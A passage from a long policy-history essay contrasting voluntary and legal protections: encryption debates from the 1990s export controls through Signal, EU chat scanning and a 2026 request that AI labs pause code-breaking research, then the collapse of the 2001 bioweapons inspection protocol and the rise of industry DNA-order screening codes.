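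Daniel Bernstein, whose lawsuit had helped to end the controls, replied on his blog, cr.yp.to, asking what would have been different if they had stayed. Whittaker had said that the huge growth of online commerce and corporate databases would not have been possible without strong encryption. But Amazon's revenue grew about a hundredfold between 1996 and 1999, while the controls were in force and most encrypted web connections used weak keys. Facebook reached half a billion users by 2010, when, according to reports from that year, connections to it weren't encrypted at all.

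Bernstein also argued that corporate surveillance was much older. Credit-reporting agencies and marketing firms were compiling computerised files on Americans by the 1960s. American telegraph companies secretly gave the NSA copies of millions of telegrams for decades, although lawyers at three of them had advised against it. Whittaker had pointed out that the NSA began its programme to undermine commercial encryption in 2000, "as if on cue". Bernstein replied that the agency had done such things for far longer, and that in 1970 it and the CIA had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and sabotaged its products.

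On trusting companies, he quoted Hughes's 1993 manifesto, which warns against corporations as well as governments. He also worried that her argument could discourage people who might otherwise act, since anyone who believes that resisting government surveillance helps corporate surveillance, and vice versa, may do nothing about either.

Bernstein has the stronger argument on causation. Whittaker never describes how keeping the export controls would have reduced corporate surveillance, and the Amazon figures show that commerce could grow quickly on weak encryption. They don't show that it could have kept doing so for another twenty years, but Whittaker bears the burden of proof on that point. Her claim about the NSA's timing is also weak.

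The quotation from the manifesto is weaker evidence than Bernstein suggests. Hughes did name corporations, but his remedy was to write software, and encryption software protects a message from outsiders. A customer who sends an order to a shop over an encrypted connection hides it from everyone except the shop. The passage Bernstein quotes from his own 1995 legal brief mentions high-tech criminals and the government, and the appeals court spoke of governments, criminals and neighbours. Neither mentions the company at the other end of the connection, which is Whittaker's concern. So the campaigners knew that companies were a danger, but their main tool could do little about a company that people had chosen to deal with.

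Whittaker's strongest point is that a right to use encryption does not determine who will get it. In 2022 police in Nebraska obtained Facebook messages between Jessica Burgess and her daughter about an abortion, and Burgess later received a two-year prison sentence. Facebook's owner, Meta, could hand over the messages because it could read them. Encrypted chats had been available in its Messenger app since 2016, but users had to turn them on.

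It is harder to judge whether the encryption campaign also weakened the case for a privacy law. Skilled people had limited time, and winning on encryption may have made other privacy problems look less urgent. But some of the same groups worked on both. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which fought the Clipper chip, published surveys in the late 1990s of how badly websites treated personal data and called for legislation. When the Federal Trade Commission explained in 1999 why it did not want a law yet, it cited the industry's privacy programmes, not encryption. If voluntary action displaced a privacy law, privacy seals are a more likely cause than PGP.

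The novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow is somewhere between the two in Pluralistic's *The Best Defense Against Rubber-Hose Cryptanalysis*. He thinks the cypherpunks were wrong to expect encryption to make the state harmless, because a defender has to avoid every mistake while a spy agency can wait for one, and because a lawless government can torture people for their passwords, which is what the old joke term "rubber-hose cryptanalysis" means. He values encryption as temporary protection for people trying to reform the law. He cites Bernstein's case as an example of law succeeding where technology failed, though he gives the court nearly all the credit for a result that also owed a lot to business lobbying.

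### Snowden, Let's Encrypt and encryption by default

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied from the agency's systems. The documents described how the NSA obtained users' data from large internet companies under secret court orders, and how it and its British counterpart tapped the private cables that Google and Yahoo each used to connect their data centres, without telling the companies. They also described efforts to plant weaknesses in commercial encryption. Reuters then reported that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million to make a flawed, NSA-designed component the default in one of its products.

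Lawmakers and courts responded slowly and in part. In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and the EU's highest court struck down an agreement that had let companies send Europeans' data to the United States. Engineers and companies moved faster. Google encrypted the cables between its data centres, and Apple and Google began to encrypt the contents of phones by default. In 2014 the engineers who write the internet's technical standards declared that mass monitoring was an attack that their designs should resist.

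When engineers at Mozilla, EFF and the University of Michigan began planning Let's Encrypt in 2012, most web pages outside shops and banks were sent unencrypted. To encrypt its pages, a website needs a certificate, a signed file that links the site's name to its public key. Certificates expired, and getting one usually cost money and took an administrator some time. Let's Encrypt made them free and automatic. A program on the website's computer requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt sends back a random code. The program puts the code at an agreed address on the site. Let's Encrypt checks that it is there, which proves that the requester controls the site, and issues a certificate for 90 days. The program also handles renewal.

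When Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015, Firefox users loaded about 40 per cent of pages over encrypted connections. By February 2020, when it issued its billionth certificate, the figure was 81 per cent. Google also contributed to the increase. It began slightly favouring encrypted sites in its search results in 2014, and from July 2018 its Chrome browser labelled every unencrypted page "not secure". Website owners had a free tool and pressure from Google to use it, but no law required them to encrypt their sites.

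### How the Signal protocol works

Messaging changed at about the same time. A PGP key might last for years, so anyone who steals it can read every recorded message encrypted to it. Trevor Perrin and Moxie Marlinspike designed the Signal protocol to limit the damage from a stolen key and to spare users from handling keys.

1. Ben's app creates a batch of key pairs and leaves the public halves on the messaging company's server, so that people can write to him while his phone is off.
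2. When Ana first writes, her app fetches some of Ben's public keys, makes a temporary pair of its own and combines them in a Diffie–Hellman exchange. In its simplest form, Ana picks a secret number *a* and Ben picks *b*. Each publishes *g* raised to that number, within a kind of arithmetic where the step is very hard to reverse, and both can then compute *g* to the power *ab*. An eavesdropper who has only the two published values cannot. Signal does this on an elliptic curve, three or four times with different pairs of keys, and mixes the results into one shared secret.
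3. The apps feed that secret into a one-way function, which gives two outputs. One output encrypts a single message. The other replaces the old secret and produces the keys for the next message. Each app deletes what it has used, so a thief who takes the phone today cannot work backwards to yesterday's keys.
4. Each time the conversation changes direction, the sender includes a fresh public key and the apps carry out another exchange. A thief who copied the keys once loses the conversation after a reply or two.

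Engineers call steps 3 and 4 the double ratchet, since a ratchet turns only one way. Users don't see these steps. The drawback is that Ana relies on the company's server to send her Ben's real keys. She can check the keys by comparing a code with Ben in person, but few people do.

Part of the money for Signal came from the Open Technology Fund, which the US government finances to help people get around censorship abroad. The fund gave the project close to $3 million. The US government thus helped pay for the most successful form of strong encryption, after its agencies had spent decades trying to contain the technology. In April 2016 WhatsApp finished turning on the Signal protocol for all its users, then more than a billion people. By 2025 WhatsApp had more than three billion users. Meta began making the protocol the default in Messenger in December 2023.

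This supports both sides of the earlier argument. A small group wrote free code, as the cypherpunks had recommended, and it protected more private conversations than any privacy law had. But it reached so many people because a few executives decided to use it, and they also decided what to leave out. WhatsApp still records a good deal about who contacts whom, whereas Signal, which runs on donations, keeps almost nothing. When a federal grand jury demanded a user's records in 2016, Signal could supply only the dates the account was created and last connected.

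### Access powers in Britain and Australia

Encryption by default cut the police off from data they had become used to getting. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple write software to get into the iPhone of a dead gunman in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after paying someone else to break into the phone. A Senate draft bill that would have required companies to decrypt data on a court's order never became law.

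Britain and Australia passed laws instead. The UK's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets ministers, with a judge's approval, order a company to maintain the ability to remove encryption it has applied, where this is practicable. The company may not reveal that it has received the order. Australia's law of December 2018 has three levels: voluntary requests, compulsory notices to use an ability the company already has, and compulsory notices to build a new one. It forbids officials to demand a "systemic weakness", but engineers doubted that anyone could build access for one suspect without weakening security for others. Australian agencies have relied almost entirely on voluntary requests, which is easier when companies know that a compulsory notice could follow.

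The best-known British order became public in February 2025, when the *Washington Post* reported that officials had told Apple to provide access to encrypted backups for users anywhere in the world. The government would not confirm it. The order targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that end-to-end encrypts most of what people store with Apple. Two weeks later Apple withdrew the setting in the UK rather than weaken it, and challenged the order before a tribunal. In August the American director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the *Financial Times* reported a new order limited to British users.

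The episode is hard to reconcile with the old hope that mathematics would protect people whatever the law said. Britain made the encryption unavailable to most residents who might have wanted it by pressuring the one company that supplied it, without anyone having to break the encryption itself. Users with the skill to encrypt their own backups could still do so, much as people with PGP could encrypt their own data in the 1990s.

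### The European scanning proposal

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse material that would let authorities order services to search private messages, including encrypted ones. A service can't search a message it can't read, so the phone would have to check it before encrypting it, which engineers call client-side scanning. Apple had announced a voluntary version for photos in 2021 and abandoned it the next year, after critics warned that governments would demand searches for other things. The critics included Matt Blaze, who had broken the Clipper chip's escrow, and Bruce Schneier. They and a dozen others argued in a 2021 paper that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices.

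Opponents of the European proposal they call Chat Control have won substantial concessions. In November 2025 the member states' governments dropped the explicit duty to scan from their own position, though critics quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) thought the text would still push companies into scanning "voluntarily". By June 2026 negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a summary by the community site anoni.net. The European Parliament had refused to discuss detection on any other terms. A temporary law of July 2026 allows services to scan messages until 3 April 2028, but it also exempts end-to-end encrypted ones.

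The remaining dispute is over who may search the unencrypted messages, and it reverses the usual positions on voluntary action. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) describes a choice between letting services scan all their users voluntarily and compelling them to scan suspects. Most governments favour the voluntary scheme. Parliament, whose members worry more about privacy, prefers judge-approved searches of particular people and would accept compulsory orders on those terms. A judge's order protects users more than a company's free choice does, because the order has to name somebody and give a reason.

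A German diplomatic cable of 18 November 2026 records that at least nine countries wanted services to be free to look for images already on police lists, new images, and adults grooming children. Parliament would allow only searches for listed images. Supporters of wider scanning have serious reasons. Spain's representative cited more than 1,000 abuse videos that Spanish organisations had found on TikTok, and the Commission's representative said that some companies do not search on a large scale across the EU because of legal uncertainty. The dispute is mainly about new images and grooming, partly because matching known images is more reliable than identifying new ones.

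The talks were tense by the end of the year. The Irish government, which chaired them, thought Parliament's negotiators "hardline", and Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that it was considering going around them to the leaders of the political groups. Ireland denied having contacted the leaders. Breyer (2026), a campaigner, wrote in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists had signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that negotiators still disagreed on important points six days before their 8 December deadline.

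The exemption for encrypted messages shows that widely used tools can shape a law. When the Commission made its proposal, WhatsApp had already encrypted its users' messages for six years, and any order to scan them would have removed that protection for a large part of Europe's population. The exemption also lets companies decide whether the scanning rules cover a message, because they choose whether to turn on end-to-end encryption. Whittaker thinks companies should not make this kind of decision alone.

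### Courts, codification and prosecutions

The strongest legal protection for encryption in Europe came from a case against Russia. In 2017 the Russian security service ordered the messaging company Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six people it suspected of terrorism. Telegram said it could not do so without weakening encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, a user, challenged the order at the European Court of Human Rights. In February 2024 the court ruled in *Podchasov v. Russia* that a legal duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate and breached the right to private life. Russia had already left the court's system, so the ruling made no difference there, but it matters as a precedent for the 46 countries that remain, including Britain and every member of the EU.

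Elsewhere the law adopted encryption with little argument. A California law that took effect in 2003 required companies to tell people when someone stole their unencrypted data, and nearly every other state copied the idea. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, lists encryption among the measures companies should consider and excuses them from warning individuals about a theft if the stolen data was unreadable. These laws codified the use of encryption and gave companies a financial reason to encrypt the data they held, though the companies kept the keys.

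Governments have been much harsher on tools for hiding payments, the area where the cypherpunks' ideas went furthest. Tornado Cash is a program on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger where anyone can follow a payment from one account to the next. Users put fixed sums into a common pool and later withdraw them to a new account, using a mathematical proof that shows they made a deposit but not which one. American officials said criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered more than a billion dollars through it. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of its developers, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. The two developers of Samourai Wallet,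 a similar tool for Bitcoin, pleaded guilty that summer and received sentences of five and four years.

Bernstein's victory gave these developers limited help, because prosecutors said they were charging them with running a service for profit while knowing that criminals used it, not with publishing code. That distinction is hard to apply to a program that nobody can switch off. In November 2024 an American appeals court held that the Treasury could not sanction the unchangeable parts of Tornado Cash because nobody owned them, and the government lifted its sanctions a few months later. Other countries don't treat encryption as speech. When French authorities arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, in August 2024, the allegations included supplying encryption without the declaration that French law requires.

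### The request to pause code-breaking research

In late 2026 the American government's worry about cryptography changed direction. On 2 December the NSA advised the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. According to the advisory, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affected some of the cryptography now in use. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the advice that night. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, told people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, which together protect most of the internet.

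Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic gave a calmer account in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the flaws lay in the underlying mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public. Neither company has said which methods the flaws affect. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, distinguishes this discovery from a second one that people had confused with it. Anthropic had already published papers on theoretical weaknesses in two of the new post-quantum methods. One of them is ML-KEM, which the NSA has announced no plans to move away from.

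The *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their research on breaking cryptography. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported for Axios that at least three companies, including Google, had told the government they were progressing much faster than expected and might plausibly break encryption with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause, partly because it feared China would steal the work, but it was unclear whether all of them did. On 8 December, Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the agency disputed this. The denial and the reports may both be partly true, since a request to stop one line of research is much narrower than slowing AI in general.

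The companies announced no pause in their joint statement. They argued that laboratories outside America were also doing such research, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. But they restricted access to the findings, declined to publish their methods, and promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. These measures are voluntary, although the companies consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when.

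The 2026 request has a precedent from before the cypherpunks. In 1979 the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, called for legal power to restrict publications on cryptography. In 1981 a committee of academics and officials instead recommended a voluntary scheme in which researchers would send the agency their papers before publication and consider its objections. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. Congress never granted the power Inman wanted, and the scheme faded as public research grew. Davida could at least attack the scheme's published terms, whereas the terms of the 2026 request are secret. VandeHei compares the NSA's wider checks on unreleased AI models to "a secret regulatory regime" that has already led the administration to reject or pull back several of them.

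The NSA, which once promoted the Clipper chip, now urges everybody to adopt stronger, post-quantum encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to it in the first half of 2027. Many ordinary users will get it without noticing, from the same few companies that supplied their existing encryption. Signal added a post-quantum method alongside its elliptic curves in 2023, so an attacker has to break both. By late 2025, more than half of the human web traffic through Cloudflare had similar protection. These changes don't protect messages that somebody recorded earlier, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting them.

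## The failed inspection protocol for biological weapons and the turn to voluntary controls, 1994–2010

On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador Donald Mahley told negotiators in Geneva that his government rejected the inspection agreement they had been drafting since 1995 to strengthen the treaty against biological weapons. The talks collapsed soon afterwards.

The protocol would have strengthened the Biological Weapons Convention, which grew out of an American decision to give up germ weapons. Cross and Klotz, in *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention*, describe how the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson toured the army's anthrax plant at Fort Detrick, Maryland, in the early 1960s and asked why the country made anthrax. His guide replied that it was much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was a reason to stop, since a country that already had nuclear weapons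 gained nothing by showing others how to kill cheaply. His reports reached President Nixon through Henry Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague, and Nixon ended the programme in November 1969.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of biological weapons in war. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans weapons for delivering germs and toxins. It also bans developing, making or keeping the germs and toxins themselves unless their type and quantity are justified by medical, protective or other peaceful work. Whether a flask of anthrax bacteria is legal therefore depends on what its owner intends to do with it.

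The Convention has no inspectors because American officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to admit them. James Leonard, the chief American negotiator, called the result a "gentleman's agreement". A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official custodians, broke it from the start and kept a weapons programme until at least 1992. South Africa began a programme in 1981 that supplied germs and poisons for assassinations. Cross and Klotz point out that diplomats dealt with both cases outside the treaty's own procedures. But the Soviet case depended on chance, because serious pressure began only after a weapons scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

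### What the protocol would have required

Iraq's germ weapons alarmed governments during the 1991 Gulf War, and the Convention's members asked a group of experts to examine ways of checking compliance. The experts studied 21 methods, from satellite photographs to surveys of scientific journals, and reported in 1993 that a combination of them would help. In September 1994 the members set up a negotiating group to consider "possible verification measures" that would be as unintrusive as possible. The group met for 24 sessions, according to *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute. The group's draft ended up with more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets, which mark disputed wording. In spring 2001 the Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, offered his own compromise text.

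This text would have required each government to declare its biodefence programmes, vaccine factories, highest-security laboratories and certain other sites that worked with dangerous germs. A new international organisation would have sent small teams to randomly chosen declared sites, and could have followed up declarations that raised questions. A government that suspected a violation could also have requested an investigation of a particular building or of a disease outbreak that looked deliberate.

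Negotiators argued about how easily an investigation should start. American drug companies wanted what diplomats called a green-light rule, which would allow an investigation only if three-quarters of the organisation's council voted for it. Some governments proposed a red-light rule, under which an investigation would go ahead unless three-quarters voted to stop it. On a council of 40, eleven members could block an investigation under the first rule or ensure that it went ahead under the second.

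The companies also wanted managed access, which the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 already allowed. Under these rules, a site's managers may cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers and restrict the inspectors' route, as long as they make a reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in some other way. A drug maker might let a team confirm that a fermenter contained no anthrax without letting it take away a sample of a valuable bacterial strain. But a weapons maker could use the same rules to hide evidence.

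By the end of the negotiations, most Western governments had stopped using the word "verification". Cross and Klotz note that the final draft never contains it but uses "transparency" dozens of times. A two-day visit could not prove that a country had no weapons, but supporters hoped the protocol would make cheating more awkward. A government with a secret programme would have had to declare the site and risk a visit, or leave it off the list and risk a foreign intelligence service finding it. Failing to declare a site would itself have been a violation, and one easier to prove than intent.

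### The collapse of July 2001

Mahley told the group that the draft "will not improve our ability to verify BWC compliance" and would do little to deter countries that wanted germ weapons. He also said it would endanger national security and confidential business information. These objections are compatible, since an inspection can in principle be too superficial to catch a violation and still reveal a trade secret. But attempts to meet the second objection had made the draft weaker at verifying compliance. John Borrie, a former New Zealand negotiator, wrote in the Arms Control Association's *The 2006 Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2006) that American positions on declarations, visits and investigations had helped to dilute the text that Washington then rejected as too weak.

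The drug industry had particular reasons to dislike inspections. In February 1994 a Russian team visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana under an agreement that let Russia, Britain and the United States look at one another's sites. The State Department handled the visit badly, and companies became warier of foreign inspectors. Chemical manufacturers, by contrast, had accepted a treaty that included inspections of their industry. Nikita Smidovich, a former UN weapons inspector whom Revill and colleagues quote, thinks they did so partly out of some "historical guilt" about chemical weapons, which biotechnology firms did not share.

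Scholars disagree about how much the industry is to blame for the protocol's failure. Some argue that companies lobbied for managed access and the green-light rule, which weakened the draft and gave officials better grounds for calling it ineffective. Others argue that the government had its own secrets and a duty to weigh the companies' complaints against national security. Between 1997 and 2000, for example, a CIA contractor tested replicas of a Soviet germ bomblet, a project whose legality under the Convention experts still dispute. The *New York Times* revealed it in September 2001, weeks after the talks collapsed.

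Mahley also wrote in 2010 that the protocol had never been a priority for senior American leaders (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2024, *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*). Officials did enough work to show why other countries' proposals would fail, but never developed alternatives that might succeed. Companies predictably resist inspection, but a government that wanted a protocol could have overruled them or designed one they could accept. The evidence therefore better fits the view that the administration had little interest in the treaty and found the industry's objections useful.

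Other governments deserve some of the blame. China, Cuba, India, Iran and Pakistan resisted strong checks throughout, and Russia proposed definitions that would have narrowed the original ban. Borrie thought it wrong to hold the United States largely responsible. The other countries could have continued without the United States, but many doubted the value of a system that left out the world's largest biotechnology industry. On the last day of a conference in December 2001, the American official John Bolton demanded that members formally end the negotiating group's mandate. He hadn't warned even close allies, and the members suspended the conference for a year. The Obama administration also declined to revive the protocol.

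Dando and Whitby believe that "two decades have been wasted" as a result. They had a stake in the protocol, since their team at Bradford University had written dozens of papers to help the negotiators. But they also argue that repeated declarations and visits would have built confidence over time, even if no single visit proved much. Revill and colleagues reply that the value of such a protocol today is "not self-evident". Revill's co-authors, Borrie and Richard Lennane, took part in the talks as diplomats and recall that the group was still some way from agreeing on a robust system when it broke up. Biological work has since spread to far more laboratories, and factories can switch products more quickly, so inspectors would learn less from a list of declared sites.

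These positions differ less than they seem to. A modest system in 2001 might have given members twenty years of experience with what inspectors can and cannot learn, and something to amend as the technology changed. Missing that was a loss even if the 2001 text would now be out of date. In 2022, members reopened the question of compliance and put possible verification measures back on the agenda.

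### From governments to terrorists

Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually blamed a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before any trial. Officials who had worried about secret state programmes in the 1990s turned their attention to terrorists and lone scientists.

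The Convention's members also changed direction. In November 2002 Tóth brokered a compromise to hold annual meetings without resuming work on the protocol. The 2003 meeting covered national laws and the security of germ collections, the 2004 meeting covered disease surveillance and responses to suspected attacks, and the 2005 meeting covered codes of conduct for scientists. Masood Khan, the Pakistani diplomat who chaired the next review conference, told the Arms Control Association that the discussions were friendlier because nobody expected them to produce binding commitments. Borrie thought the meetings also appealed to governments because they found terrorism a more comfortable subject than one another's compliance.

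A code of conduct is a written statement of what a profession expects of its members, such as considering how others might misuse their results and reporting suspicious behaviour. It costs little and can reach scientists whom no inspector would visit. But the codes under discussion carried few penalties, and a scientist planning an attack would ignore them. They were probably most useful for teaching well-meaning researchers to recognise a problem. Interest in them continued, and in 2016 China proposed a draft code developed at Tianjin University.

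Some of the new measures were compulsory. A 2002 American law required laboratories holding the most dangerous germs to register with the government. In April 2004 the UN Security Council ordered every country to pass laws that would keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from terrorists. The United States also greatly increased its spending on biodefence. This created a risk, because some defensive experiments involve making the agents they are meant to defend against, and other countries may not believe the work is defensive.

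Research was the area where scientists had the most freedom to set their own rules. In 2001 Australian scientists who were trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated animals. A US National Research Council committee, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, considered such cases and published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* in 2004. The Fink report listed seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before they began, including any that would make a vaccine useless, help a germ spread more easily or make it resistant to treatment. It proposed that the local committees that already checked gene-splicing experiments should review them, and that journal editors should decide what was too dangerous to print. The government accepted the report's proposal for a national advisory board, which began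 work in 2005.

### The dispute over self-governance in 2006

Synthetic biologists, who design and build genetic material, were among the first to try writing rules for themselves. In 2002 researchers had assembled a working poliovirus from ordered DNA, and in 2005 another team recreated the 1918 influenza virus. *Starting from scratch* (Ball, 2004) found that people in the field generally wanted more discussion of the risks but had not yet called for a summit. Tom Knight, an engineer at MIT, thought people could either keep a dangerous technology secret or "do it faster and better than everyone else", and that only the second was realistic. ETC Group (2006), a Canadian-based organisation that campaigns on new technologies and opposed his approach, quoted him in a briefing.

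In May 2006 about 300 people met at Berkeley for synthetic biology's second international conference. Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at the university, had drafted safety and security proposals for them to vote on, including better software for spotting dangerous DNA orders and a boycott of suppliers that did not check their orders. Days before the meeting, 38 organisations, including Greenpeace, GeneWatch UK and trade unionists, published an open letter asking the scientists to withdraw the plan. GMWatch's *Global Coalition Sounds the Alarm on Synthetic Biology* (2006) reprints the letter.

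The signatories argued that the Asilomar meeting of 1975 had delayed proper regulation of genetic engineering by letting scientists define the problem as one of laboratory safety. They thought the Berkeley proposals would do the same and would barely hinder anyone malicious, and that they left out questions such as who would own the technology and who might lose out. They acknowledged that scientists might reasonably look for good practices while there was no regulation, but said the remedy for its absence was to join the public in demanding government action.

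The history gives them some support. Congress considered several bills on genetic engineering in the late 1970s and passed none, while the guidelines that followed Asilomar were binding only on researchers with federal funding. UCSF's *Scientists Ponder Human Impacts of Synthetic Biology* (2006) quotes a report in *Nature* that the Berkeley scientists hoped self-regulation would "stave off" outside controls. The article itself drew the opposite lesson from the 1970s, blaming scientists for acting too late, after some cities had already banned the work.

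The conference did not adopt the code (The Kurzweil Library, *Synthetic biologists reject controversial guidelines*, 2006). Its participants instead published a draft declaration (OpenWetWare, *Declaration of the Second International Meeting on Synthetic Biology*, 2006). They promised to develop free screening software, asked every DNA company to check its orders and customers, and encouraged people not to buy from companies that refused. They also supported talks "with all stakeholders" on ways of governing the field, "including self-governance". They had therefore kept most of the security measures but no longer claimed to be settling the matter by themselves.

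In January 2007 Drew Endy, an MIT biologist who had helped to organise the declaration, called ETC Group's charge that the field was racing ahead without forethought "impressively inaccurate" and said the field was unusually open and self-critical. The group's research director replied in Salon's *ETC Group warns against “bio-error”* (2007) that articles in scientific journals were no substitute for public debate, and that two of her colleagues had tried to register for the Berkeley meeting and been told it was full. In October 2007 a team including the J. Craig Venter Institute published the policy study that the declaration had promised, with options for DNA suppliers, owners of DNA-making machines and their customers. ETC Group dismissed it in *Syns of Omission* (2007) for ignoring wider social concerns.

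Scientists retreated from self-governance in 2006, but no binding rule followed, which suggests that self-governance had not been the main obstacle to regulation. The letter's signatories were probably right about the scientists' motives but wrong to expect a broader public process to begin once the scientists stepped back.

### How DNA companies came to screen orders

The practical controls came from companies that supply DNA. Customers order a gene by entering its sequence on a supplier's website, and the DNA arrives by post. In *Double-Edged DNA*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2010, Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, traced how suppliers began to check these orders. Blue Heron Biotechnology, founded near Seattle in 2001, at first checked only who its customers were. After the anthrax letters, it also began to check what they ordered, using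 a program called Blackwatch.

The program compares each requested sequence with a database of sequences from known germs. If it finds a close match, an expert works out what the matching gene does, confirms the customer's identity and asks what the DNA is for. In July 2009 a Japanese government laboratory ordered about 30 per cent of the genome of Lujo virus, which causes a deadly fever. Blue Heron concluded that the laboratory probably wanted it for vaccine research, and filled the order. By 2010 the firm had flagged many sequences but had found no customers with bad intentions. There may have been none, or they may have gone elsewhere.

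In a 2005 survey, only five of twelve DNA synthesis companies systematically checked their orders. In June 2006 the *Guardian* reported that its journalists had bought a fragment of smallpox DNA by post. That summer, seven firms formed a consortium and worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders. It was ready in October 2007. The consortium depended on volunteers and gradually became inactive.

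Oye (2012), in *Proactive and Adaptive Governance of Emerging Risks*, gives the newspaper most of the credit for getting companies to screen. The same reporters had approached Randy Rettberg, who ran a student competition in synthetic biology. He found them suspicious and later said he would have reported them to the FBI if he had known how. Oye thinks that reporting them would have spoiled the story and left the world less safe, because companies would have had no motive to act. This is a little too strong, since Blue Heron and several others were already screening. The scandal more plausibly spread the practice and gave firms a reason to agree on a standard.

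### Two industry codes and the American guidance

Five German companies formed a second group, the International Association of Synthetic Biology (IASB), in 2007 and spent the next two years working on a code of conduct. In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 and Geneart, proposed a cheaper method of screening, in which software would compare orders with a fixed list of dangerous sequences and no expert would review the results. Other firms objected that this was weaker than their existing screening, and by September the two companies had backed down.

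The IASB finished its code on 3 November 2009. Maurer, who had helped write it, told Lok in *Gene-makers put forward security standards* that if enough companies signed, "the war will be over". On 19 November, Geneart, DNA2.0, Blue Heron and two other companies, which together had about 80 per cent of the market, announced their own group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), with its own protocol. Blue Heron and Geneart had disliked the IASB's plan to leave technical details to a panel of experts that did not answer to the companies.

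| | IASB code, November 2009 | IGSC protocol, November 2009 | US guidance, October 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Smaller firms, in open workshops | The five largest suppliers, in private | Federal agencies, after public comment |
| What triggers a closer look | A link to a disease-causing organism | A link to disease in international sequence databases | A closer match to a germ or toxin on the US control list than to anything else |
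| Who checks a match | A molecular biologist or similar expert | A human expert | The company, through follow-up screening |

The two codes required nearly the same thing, so they did not compete for members by asking less of them, as rival schemes usually do. Pressure to weaken the standards had already failed before either code appeared. Tucker argued in Issues in Science and Technology that screening cost so little compared with a firm's other expenses that nobody gained much by skipping it, while big customers such as AstraZeneca insisted on it. The codes differed mainly in who controlled them, since smaller companies could join the IGSC's standard but had no say in changing it.

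The government's advisory board had recommended in December 2006 that Washington require companies to screen orders. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead because they feared that a rule would slow research, favour foreign suppliers and go out of date. Their draft of November 2009 used a "Best Match" test, which flagged an order only if its closest relative in the database was on the official list of 82 dangerous germs and toxins. That list left out the SARS virus, so an order for SARS genes could have passed. Scientists at a workshop in January 2010 said the test was weaker than either industry code and might tempt firms to do less, but the final guidance kept it. The large suppliers continued to use their own stricter protocol.

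Managers interviewed by Oye said they complied because screening cost little, they could blame delays on the government, and they feared lawsuits if a customer misused DNA they had sold without checking. They also expected that ignoring the guidelines would bring compulsory rules, especially in Europe. Oye concluded that the industry's united response had defused the calls for regulation that followed the *Guardian*'s story. He meant this as praise, but he was also describing how voluntary action displaced regulation, although the officials' own reasons suggest that they might have avoided making a rule anyway.

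Not all the companies saw their code as a substitute for law. In Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis*, Markus Fischer of Entelechon, the IASB code's main author, predicted that legislation would probably complement it once the field matured. Tucker suggested that governments could require the researchers they funded to buy only from suppliers that screened, and the US government later took up the idea.

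### Different people with a different worry

Most of the people who had worked on the failed protocol did not go on to build the screening system. The Bradford team had published 33 briefing papers and 22 evaluations for the negotiators by August 2001, and in the last of these it called the American decision "A Huge Mistake based on Illogical Assessments". The team kept writing papers for the Convention's meetings until at least 2012. Borrie and Lennane also stayed in disarmament work. The screening codes came from company scientists, a lawyer, academic engineers and the FBI, few of whom had been involved with the protocol.

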